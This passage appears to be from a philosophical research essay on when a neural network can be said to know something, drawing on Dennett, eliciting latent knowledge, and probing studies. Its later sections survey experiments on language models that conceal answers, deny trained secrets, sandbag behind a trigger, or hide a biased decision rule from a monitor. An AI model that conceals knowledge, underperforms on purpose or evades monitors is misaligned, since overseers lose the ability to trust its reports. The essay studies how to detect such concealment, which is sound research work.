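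| Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition | Activations or weights | A researcher who wants to interpret them | The features or components, and any errors |
| ARC's estimates since 2025 | A network's average output | An algorithm | Computing time, with a generous limit on length |

An observer who wants to predict a chat model has little use for an explanation that is as long as the model's list of parameters, and Dennett was right to leave out the mechanism for this purpose. He accepted any description shorter than the bit map, so the contest between the two reporters would not have worried him if their predictions were equally good.

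The owner of the vault does have to choose a reporter, and can't choose by length, because the human simulator may be shorter and still give the wrong answer about the diamond. The glider test is more promising because it depends on what happened inside the predictor this time, but it isn't a test of beliefs. If it flags some footage, the owner learns that the usual reason for seeing a diamond on the screen doesn't apply, which could mean a thief, a new camera or a robot that has polished the stone. The owner still needs a translator to learn which of these the predictor expects.

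## A stored fact that never affects behaviour

A reporter that translated everything inside a network might report facts that the network never uses. Suppose a model only forecasts whether it will rain, but someone who knew how to read its parameters could find in them that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Attributing this belief to the model doesn't help an observer predict its forecasts, and stating it takes extra bits, so the shortest description of what the model does leaves it out. Dennett's test therefore gives no reason to attribute this knowledge to the model, even though the fact is stored in its parameters.

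Dennett held that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. On his definition, a stored fact that never affects behaviour is therefore not a belief, so the test has not failed to detect one. Some philosophers and alignment researchers think this conclusion is wrong.

### The map on the sinking ship

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked how to test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in some part of a physical system. He rejected four answers in the series that this post opened. One was that knowledge is resemblance, but a map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like the coast it represents. Another was that knowledge is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, but even a rock has this, because light leaves traces of the surroundings on it. A third counted only digital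 states, which excludes the rock but implies that a camera that records constantly would know more than a person.

The remaining answer is the closest to Dennett's. It defines knowledge as whatever produces effective action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series, makes this definition precise with a thought experiment. Suppose a go-kart's computer looks ahead and plans for a right turn. We freeze the world as the go-kart enters the turn, swap in a left turn, and compare its driving with how it would have driven had the turn always been a left. It drives worse because it had partly committed to turning right, and the difference measures how much it knew about the turn. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. It drives the same way in both cases, so by this measure it knew nothing about the turn. That remains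 true if we add a hard drive that records all its sensor data, even though the drive then holds more information about the track than the first go-kart does.

In Flint's counterexample, the crew of a sailing ship maps a coastline accurately, but the ship sinks before anyone shares the map or acts on it. By this definition, no knowledge accumulated on board. Flint found this strange because a visitor could have watched an accurate map taking shape. He concluded that we should be able to recognise knowledge that nobody uses, or else understand why we can't.

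The ship is a less serious problem for Dennett than for Flint's definition. Drawing is also behaviour, and an observer who knows the coast and assumes that the crew are charting it can predict the lines they draw. The crew would also have steered by the map if the ship had survived. Flint tried to exclude this possibility, in the discussion below his first post, by supposing that the ship was heading for a storm that would certainly destroy it. But a wine glass is fragile even if it is certain that nobody will ever drop it. Likewise, if we moved the ship out of the storm to a different coast, the crew would steer by the wrong map.

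A reader of the later post objected that the hard drive deserves the same treatment as the map, since someone could retrieve it too and find accurate recordings. The reader suggested that the two differ in how much computation a driver or navigator would need to use the information to choose a turn. That seems right, but it makes the difference between a map and a recording a matter of degree.

### The weather watchers

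Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, but they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post that quotes the passage, reports a reply by the philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker. They deny that the Weather Watchers have desires, because a desire requires something that one could do about it. The post allows that there might be desires that never show, but says nobody would have any reason to suppose so, just as nobody would have any reason to suppose there was a force that an equal and opposite force always cancels.

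To an observer, a Weather Watcher is like a lectern. Whether we say it believes that it is raining or that the sun is out, we predict that it will stay where it is, and neither belief shortens the description of its behaviour. Dennett therefore has to say that it has no beliefs, though Strawson stipulates that it does.

Strawson had reasons for thinking that a stored fact might never affect behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he held that beliefs and desires require consciousness, and that desire has more to do with pleasure and displeasure than with action. A neurological injury might even leave a person with feelings but no dispositions to act. That loss alone would not show that she no longer knows her own name.

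Some philosophers who define belief by dispositions include dispositions to feel surprise or draw conclusions. On this view, a Weather Watcher can believe it will rain, because sunshine would surprise it. The belief has effects only inside the creature, so the view gives a reason to accept beliefs that never affect behaviour, but not beliefs that affect nothing. We know what happens inside a Weather Watcher only from Strawson's description, whereas engineers can examine what influences what in a network.

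### Answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that language models contain but do not express. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such questions are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer.

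For each question they collected the model's most likely answer, found by choosing the most probable word at each step, and 1,000 more answers sampled at random. They added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing, and used another language model to mark every answer as right or wrong. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as

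K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The value of K depends on how one scores the answers. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores based on the probabilities the model gives to words: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and a proposed answer. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

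One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. With the correct answer added to Gemma's sampled answers, there were two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight right-wrong pairs.

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
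| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | Volvo Buses and BMW Group, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and kind of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

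Dennett's test misses the fact here and also strongly favours the false belief that BMW makes the B58. Gemma gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76, so an observer who attributes that belief to it can encode the answer "BMW" in about 0.4 bits. An observer who attributes the belief that Volvo Buses makes the B58, and expects Gemma to say so 95% of the time, needs at least 4.3 bits to encode the same answer.

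It is less clear that Gemma's knowledge of the bus never affects its behaviour. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.98, so the knowledge may have affected that answer, though "BMW Group" got the same score. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who can't recall a name often recognise it when they hear it, and recognising a name is also behaviour. The researchers define knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external one, but they tested only three external scores, so another question might still bring out the answer.

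Luck is a poor explanation for how often the probe ranked the correct answer first. The 9% is about one in six of the questions for which every sampled answer was wrong. If a question had 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first only once in 51 times. But the probe could have learned what right answers tend to look like, for example that the name of a company is a better answer than the name of an engine. That would improve its rankings even where the model had stored nothing about who makes what.

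The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy to 23.7%, and would have raised it to 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The information the probe reads can therefore improve answers if someone uses the probe to choose them, but this leaves open whether the model itself uses that information for anything.

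### Properties that a network doesn't need

Researchers had already found that networks retain information they don't need. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their probes recovered linguistic properties, such as verb tense, even when the task didn't require them. Much of this information came from the lists of numbers that initially represented the words, which were produced by earlier training. In artificial tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that varied at random in the data.

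A network can store information that never affects its behaviour, because training reduces wrong outputs and usually does nothing to remove surplus information. Imagine a network that sorts hotel reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The word "Canberra" enters as a list of numbers, and some trace of it will probably survive for several layers, so a probe could be used to identify the hotel's city. The network has this information, but it would be misleading to say that it knows where the hotel is, since it would rate the review the same way wherever the hotel was.

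### Which behaviour counts as data

If only a system's actual behaviour counts as data, facts that never affect its behaviour don't count as knowledge, but the same rule excludes a good deal of ordinary knowledge. If only one of two identical copies of a chat model had been asked for the capital of Australia, that copy might count as knowing the answer while the other did not. Dennett never limited the data to actual behaviour. His answer to Nozick depended on other movements the stockbroker could have made to place the same order, and an observer who predicts a system normally makes claims about what it would do.

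If possible behaviour also counts, we have to decide which possibilities to allow. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) discusses the same problem for desires. Milligan points out that, without some limit, he has a disposition to create universes, because he would create them if he became a deity whose powers served that purpose. Strawson proposed that the conditions that trigger a disposition may not include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into Milligan. Milligan wants a stricter limit, but one that still allows some changes in the agent, since an ordinary opera-goer has to notice that the opera is over before applauding.

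For knowledge, the natural limit is that the change must not supply the fact. A prompt can break this rule even without containing the answer. Suppose an experimenter tries 40 prompts with the same four cities, finds one that makes the model output Canberra, and concludes that the model knew the answer all along. A model that guessed at random would almost certainly output Canberra at least once in 40 attempts. By choosing the prompt after seeing the answers, the experimenter supplied the two bits needed to pick one city out of four. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the prompt using some countries and then testing it on others.

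The same precaution works for further training. If engineers train a model on the sentence "Volvo Buses makes the B58", its later answer is no evidence of what it knew before. But suppose they train it on 2,000 questions about who is married to whom, and it then does much better on 1,700 new questions about other people's marriages. If each new answer is one of about 1,000 plausible names, it takes about ten bits to specify, or 17,000 bits for all of them. The training questions supply almost none of those bits. If the model now gets most of the answers right, most of the information must have been in it already.

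This reasoning is weaker for facts that follow a rule. A model trained on other capitals could learn the largest-city rule and then get many countries right without having stored anything about them. It could also learn to copy the manufacturer's name from the question, which would give "Volvo" for the B58. An experimenter has to work out how much of the improvement such rules could explain before crediting the rest to the model.

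Even if the training supplied none of the facts, it doesn't follow that the model knew them beforehand. Imagine teaching English to the man who owned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but couldn't read it. After enough lessons he can tell us when Lisbon had its great earthquake, although no lesson mentioned Lisbon. The date was in the book all along, but he didn't know it until he could read. A clearer prompt only makes the question easier to understand, so a correct answer suggests that the model already knew the fact. Long training may be more like the English lessons, in which case a correct answer shows only that the model had stored the information. There is no exact boundary between the two, but the more training it takes to get an answer, the weaker the case that the model knew it before.

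### Activations as data

An observer could also count a network's activations as data. Attributing idle knowledge to the network may then save bits, because someone who knows that the hotel network keeps track of cities can better predict its activations when a review mentions Canberra. But this no longer tests behaviour, and it would count far too much as knowledge. The early activations carry nearly all the information in the review, including the number of commas, just as Flint's rock carries traces of everything around it.

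Chloe Thompson, a reader of Flint's first post, suggested a measure based on description length. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | r) the length of the shortest program that produces x when given r, then the knowledge about x in r is

K(x) − K(x | r).

If a coastline takes 10,000 bits to describe, but someone who already has a map needs only 200 bits of instructions for reading it, then the map contains 9,800 bits of knowledge about the coast. By this measure, 10,000 hours of video from passing ships could contain just as much knowledge, provided that a short program can reconstruct the coast from the video, even if the program takes a century to run. As with Dennett's chess machine in the Game of Life, the number of bits doesn't reflect the amount of computation. Thompson noticed this problem soon afterwards.

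Limiting a reader's computation would help, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. But any limit seems arbitrary unless we specify the reader. Another commenter on Flint's series thought that we credit the map on the sinking ship with knowledge because we expect the world to contain people who can read maps. That is a good reason to call the map a store of knowledge, as we would a library, but there is no similar population of people who can read a network's activations. Only the rest of the network regularly reads them, so it makes sense to ask what it does with them.

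### Knowledge that lowers the loss

Christiano and colleagues require roughly this when they tie knowledge to information that lowers the model's loss. In a discussion of their report, Paul Christiano explained that they want to say a model knows something only if its behaviour depends on the fact in this way, even if the model can't report that it does. A model that conceals an answer may well meet this condition, but the hotel network doesn't know which city a hotel is in, because the city makes no difference to its verdict.

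This restriction might also make the vault problem easier to solve. A reporter that had to extract everything anyone could infer from the predictor's activations might need to be far more complicated than the predictor. If it only has to translate what the predictor uses, Christiano saw some hope that it would need to be no more complicated than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an allowance for the complexity of the human's model of the world. He preferred to leave borderline cases until someone has a method that works in the obvious ones.

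Excluding knowledge that never affects behaviour seems harmless in the case of camera tampering. The predictor needs information about the tampering to forecast the footage, so the reporter ought to pass it on.

The exclusion is more of a problem if a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. If the predictor has to predict footage of the thief's hands, it probably needs to represent the swap. But if the lights are off and the footage would be the same either way, it doesn't need to distinguish the diamond from the fake. Its activations might still contain a trace of the swap, left over from some other calculation. Even then, the definition implies that the predictor doesn't know about the fake and that a reporter that omits it hasn't failed, although the owner would very much want to know.

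The owner could put the stone on a scale and train the predictor to forecast its weight as well. If the fake is lighter, the swap then affects the loss, so training favours keeping track of it. But a thief could match the weight too, and Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on adding one sensor after another. A definition based on use therefore protects the owner only against changes that affect something the predictor has to forecast.

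Unused information can also become useful later. Flint imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built a detailed model of human psychology. He would be concerned whether or not it acted on that model, and might want to switch it off. He would worry much less if it had only stored some videos of people, although someone could construct the same model from them. He cares about how ready the information is for use. The definition based on loss doesn't measure this, because it treats an unused model of psychology the same as an unused video. It would count the model as knowledge only once the vacuum cleaner had started to use it, which is too late to prevent that use. Similarly, a chat model might contain somebody's medical history without ever having used it to answer a question. Whoever is responsible for the chat model should care about that, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

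We do not yet know whether the definition would count the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found. Gemma might use the fact that Volvo Buses makes the B58 when it predicts the next word of an article about old buses, even though it answers "BMW" to a direct question. The fact would then lower its loss, so it would not be idle. Researchers could test this by altering the activations that the probe reads while the model processes such an article, as Li and colleagues did with the discs in Othello. If the model's predictions shift towards text that would fit a bus made by BMW, the model was using the fact. If no alteration changes the predictions, probably only the probe uses what it found.

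## A model that knows an answer and conceals it

The shortest description of a model's behaviour can leave out a fact that the model never uses. But if the model uses a fact to avoid giving the right answer, leaving out that fact makes its answers harder to predict.

An observer who attributes concealed knowledge to a model gives it the same belief as a truthful model but a different desire. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia says "Canberra" if it wants to be truthful and names another city if it wants to mislead. The belief still helps to predict the misleading answer, but only by ruling out Canberra.

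### One hundred questions

Suppose an examiner sets a model 100 questions with four options each, and the model gets every one wrong. A model that knew nothing and guessed would get about 25 right. If the observer assumes that it is guessing, each answer takes two bits, or 200 in all. If the observer assumes that it knows the right answer and avoids it, only three options remain, and each answer takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The saving is

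100 × (log₂ 4 − log₂ 3) ≈ 41.5 bits,

which corresponds to odds of about three trillion to one against guessing.

The observer must also use some bits to state the desire to mislead. If that takes 30 bits, concealment still gives the shorter description by about 11 bits, but it wouldn't with only 50 questions. The calculation also assumes that the observer has the answer key, since "it knows the answers" is a short description only for someone who can look them up. An observer without the answer key, such as the owner of the vault, would have to list the model's 100 beliefs at two bits each, which is far more than the attribution saves.

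The 41.5 bits are evidence against guessing, but not against every kind of ignorance. Someone might have trained the model on an answer key in which every answer was wrong, or the examiner might have picked questions about which most people share a misconception. The model would then sincerely give 100 wrong answers, and the hypothesis that it is always mistaken would predict them as well as the hypothesis that it always avoids the truth. A run of 100 wrong answers is too unlikely to be luck, so information about the right answers must have influenced the result, but perhaps only the person who wrote the wrong key had that information.

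A more careful model could answer a random quarter of the questions correctly and spread its other answers evenly over the wrong options. Each option would then have a probability of one in four, just as if the model were guessing, so the answers wouldn't show whether it was guessing or hiding what it knew, however many questions it was asked. The minimum description length principle would still select ignorance, even if the model knew every answer, because that reading doesn't need the 30 bits for a desire to mislead. The model might behave differently when it had no reason to hide anything, so the result again depends on which behaviour counts as data.

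### Putnam's super-spartans

Hilary Putnam described a similar problem about pain in *Brains and Behavior* (1963). He was arguing against logical behaviourists, who held that talk about pain is really talk about how people behave or are disposed to behave. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel and dislike pain as much as anyone but, on principle, never wince or cry out. Because they might still say calmly that something hurts, he then imagined people who have kept up the practice for so long that they never speak of pain and pretend not to know what the word means.

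A behaviourist can reply that these people are still disposed to cry out, because they would if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. But this reply uses a desire to describe the disposition, so it no longer explains pain in terms of behaviour alone. Someone who felt nothing would also cry out if they came to want sympathy. The behaviourist must therefore imagine the person without the wish to hide pain and with no new wish added, which requires knowing what the person already wants.

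Dennett can use the reply more easily, since he attributes beliefs and desires together and never tried to define mental states one at a time. The example is also less convincing for belief than for pain. A super-spartan could plausibly feel as much pain as anyone without ever showing it, but he will keep his hand off a stove he believes is hot. Likewise, a model that hides an answer in an examination may use it elsewhere. But an observer who doesn't already know the model's desires still has to infer both them and its beliefs from the same behaviour.

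### Goals, rationality and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the simplest combination of goals and rationality that fits an agent's behavior is not necessarily the right one. The same may be true of the simplest combination of belief and desire.

They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so the machine has to infer two things. One is a reward function R, which gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they do in every situation, the pair must satisfy

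p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π completely, so it can't learn anything more by watching. Even then, any reward function at all is possible, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. For a fairly good chess player, the possible pairs include these:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| p, which is fairly rational | R, for winning | Wants to win and plays fairly well |
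| −p, which does what p would do for the opposite reward | −R, for losing | Wants to lose and is bad at it |
| Ignores the reward and produces π | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and simply makes these moves |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that π makes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move that π makes, 0 for any other | Wants to avoid exactly these moves and always fails |

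The next step is to compare lengths. Let K(p, R) be the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Given such a program, one can run the planner on the reward to get π, then add a few lines that turn π into one of the last three pairs in the table. So for any pair that fits the behaviour,

K(last three pairs) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the added lines. The sensible pair can therefore never be shorter than the three odd ones by more than c. The second pair in the table differs from the first only by two minus signs, so its length is also about the same. The value of c depends on the language, so one has to forbid tricks like the code that names frame F.

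Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible pair is longer than the odd ones. People will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this bias is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include how much of each purchase is due to the bias and how much to the buyer's taste. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and one person's judgement may change with the order of the questions. This suggests that separating taste from bias requires information that isn't in π.

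The result also creates a problem for Bennett's condition that a description using beliefs must be shorter than any description without them. In Orseau and colleagues' comparison, a planner supplied with a goal could itself count as a device. Similarly, if every program counts as a description without beliefs, no intentional description can be shorter than all of its rivals by more than a small constant. Bennett's condition therefore works only if we limit the rivals to descriptions that someone could find and use.

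### From goals to beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner contains all the human failings that an observer has to allow for, including false beliefs. They did not separate beliefs from the rest of the planner, but one can construct similar pairs of beliefs and desires.

Suppose a model correctly sorts 100 statements into true and false. One observer says it believes the truth and reports it, while another says it always believes the opposite and lies. Both descriptions predict all 100 answers, and the second is longer only by the few bits needed for "opposite" and "lies". The second description works less neatly for questions with four options, because no particular city is the opposite of "Canberra".

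Assuming perfect rationality doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a guard is willing to pay up to $1,000 to prevent a theft tonight. She may think that a theft has a probability of 50% and would cost her $2,000, or that it has a probability of 10% and would cost her $10,000, since

0.5 × $2,000 = 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000.

Her choice depends only on the probability of theft multiplied by the loss it would cause her, so an observer can explain the same choice by assuming a higher probability and a proportionally smaller loss. Offering her a bet on the theft would help only if the observer can assume she values the winnings equally whether or not the theft happens.

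So the result carries over quite well, but some attributions are better than others. Simplicity still rules out inventing a separate false belief and a separate motive for each answer, though it doesn't rule out a few short readings that seem perverse. Those readings matter to the owner of the vault, who wants to know what the predictor knows, but not to someone who only wants predictions, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. The owner already has reason to distrust simplicity, since the human simulator may be shorter than an honest reporter.

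Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Dennett's intentional stance already includes assumptions of this kind, because an observer starts by attributing to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This rules out interpreting a model as believing only falsehoods, but it doesn't settle whether a model is concealing an answer. If a model trained to be helpful gives a wrong answer to a question whose answer it had every opportunity to learn, the observer must give up either the assumption that it knows the answer or the assumption that it wants what its makers trained it to want, and Dennett's procedure doesn't determine which.

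Two readings that imply the same answers may imply different activations, so evidence from inside the model can decide between them. A sceptic could still treat the activations as more behaviour and invent perverse readings of them too. Using this evidence therefore also requires assuming that a state which carries the right answer when the model gives it openly still carries it when the model says something else. Experimenters can at least test this assumption by changing the state.

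### Alice and Bob

In an early test of this idea, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. With 12 sets of questions and eight base models, they produced 96 "quirky" models.

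The researchers trained probes on the activations from Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's. Because the truth and the model's answer are the same for Alice but differ for Bob, this tested which of the two the probes had learned to detect. In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to track the truth, even though the model was giving Bob's answers. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

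The scores measure how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, a probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, while a probe given the correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best kind of probe trained only on Alice's *easy* questions scored 0.79, which Mallen and colleagues describe as recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the figure was 89%. Another method, related to ARC's search for anomalies, used unusual patterns in the probes' readings to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with a score of about 0.95.

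These results show that the right answer was present in the activations when the model gave the wrong one, but not that the model was concealing it. Whether the model used the right answer probably depends on the task. A network more or less has to work out the real sum to tell that the first digit of a stated sum is one too high. But when asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checked for words like "not" and "nobody", which doesn't require the right answer. The best kind of probe recovered a similar share of the gap on both tasks, 81% for addition and 86% for this one, so here too the probes' success doesn't show whether the model uses what they find.

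### Secrets that a model uses

Later experiments tried to make sure that a model used what it was hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

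The same group then trained three families of such models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). These were the Taboo models, a model that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and models that treated every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The gender models, for example, had to choose between two answers when the better one depended on the user's gender. All three families did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt.

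Dennett's test can detect concealed knowledge of this kind, because the model's advice depends on the user's gender even though it falsely denies knowing it. On 100 such questions, an observer who thinks the model doesn't know the user's gender needs 100 bits to record its choices. An observer who attributes the belief to the model needs one bit to specify it, and even if the wish to deny it takes another 30, the total is only 31.

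The researchers then asked a smaller language model to guess the secrets. It did better when given information from inside the secret-keeping model, such as the words that the intermediate activations seemed to make more likely. For direct questions about the secret, the most successful method was to have the secret-keeping model continue a text that someone else had begun. This worked more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but much less well for the Taboo word.

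The internal methods were weaker on direct questions, according to Cywiński and colleagues because a model can refuse to reveal its secret without first recalling it. The secret is then missing from the activations even though the model knows it. So failing to find a fact in the activations is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it, unless the task requires the model to use that fact.

### Hiding an answer and lacking it

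The four-option examination is a better test in this respect because the model sees the right answer among the options. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a method that police have used on suspects. The examiner shows the suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto measured the model's activations at the end of each option. He first used questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, and calculated the average difference in activations between the right option and the wrong ones. He then looked for the same difference when the model was concealing its answers.

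When eight models from five families were told to deceive, the method picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it succeeded 28% to 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. The results were similar for a model that Dingeto had trained to do badly unless it received a signal: 85%, against 30% on questions it couldn't answer. After a procedure to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, the method's success on that subject fell to the level for unknown questions.

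This is the kind of evidence that the answers of a careful concealer don't provide. Suppose the method is right 80% of the time when a model knows the answer and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the model does know, each question gives on average

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.77 bits

in favour of knowledge. If the questions are independent, 100 of them give about 77 bits, even when the answers themselves give none.

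Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the difference he measured. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same size. This is far less than the near-complete control that Li and colleagues had over the discs in Othello. The method also requires questions that the model, or an earlier version of it, has answered honestly, and Dingeto acknowledges that the method can fail for a model trained against it. A low score after an attempt to remove knowledge doesn't show that none is left, because a little further training can bring some of it back.

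### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Testing any such method requires examples in which a model is known to be hiding something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that there are no clear examples of the most worrying kind, strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They take a pragmatic version of Dennett's view of belief.

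Smith and colleagues first need to distinguish strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect's body deceives predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if he thought his opponent believed something else. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and Smith and colleagues think these models are probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

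A harder example is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning them. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect the bias. The model might have planned to deceive the monitor, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think one would have to investigate to know.

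The second problem is that the model may be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and only it knows that there has been an incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such instructions were plausible in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they weren't. Asked who would write them, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. The researchers admit that the question itself may have made the model suspicious, but Gemini had described its posture and voice before being asked.

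In another test, the user claimed that the right answer would help him do serious harm, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model that intended to fool the user would be unlikely to tell him, though Gemma 3 may have intended to fool him and been unable to suppress its habit of explaining itself.

The third problem is that a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Its later claim to be Qwen could be called a lie, since it normally says that it is Gemini. But it kept making the claim after they told it to stop role-playing, which was nearly always enough to end the MASK roles. It did stop if they had originally told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed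 its belief about itself.

They also considered whether Gemini was just following its instructions, and thought this unlikely because it didn't cling to obviously fictional characters in the same way. That argument seems reasonable but not decisive, since a model might treat "You are Qwen" as a standing order and "Pretend you are Qwen" as a game. Gemini returned to its usual identity when they gave it convincing evidence. A model whose belief had changed ought to do that, but a model obeying an order might also do it once the order became absurd.

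Smith and colleagues trace all three problems to a triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two, we can often predict the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are statements. If a banker says that the money is safe but quietly withdraws his own, his action contradicts his statement. If a chat model says one thing now and another later, we have only two statements, and it isn't obvious which one expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best, and that the beliefs may be underdetermined.

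Their example of an underdetermined belief is mild. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but he certainly believes it is at home. Whether a model knows an answer at all is a larger question, more like the disagreement over Ella, and the keycard example doesn't show that this question has no answer. The missing parts of the triad are a better reason for doubt, and researchers can work on them by giving a model tasks in which its actions could contradict its words, as Smith and colleagues recommend.

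The three problems also affect knowledge differently. A reflex or a role may remove the intention to deceive without removing the knowledge. If a model gives 100 wrong answers to anyone called Alice and 100 right ones to everyone else, it has the right answers, whatever triggers the wrong ones. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares a model in a deceptive role to a person who reads out a misleading script. The strategy came from the script, but the reader may know that the script is false. A changed belief is a more serious problem, because a model that no longer believes the truth isn't concealing it.

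### Planted secrets and spontaneous ones

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who train a secret into a model still have to find out whether it acquired the belief, because training directly shapes what a model does, not what it believes. The evidence of belief is stronger for the gender models than for most, since they act on the fact they deny. A planted secret can also leave artificial traces. In an early version of their experiments, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models on little except the secret. The internal methods then worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models because the secret had biased all their activations. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data corrected this.

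*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, addresses another weakness of planted secrets. Many such models confess as soon as someone asks, which makes them poor stand-ins for a model that really conceals something, so the collection uses models trained not to confess. But it is hard to be sure that these models have the behaviour they are supposed to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models against a standard set in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven met the standard.

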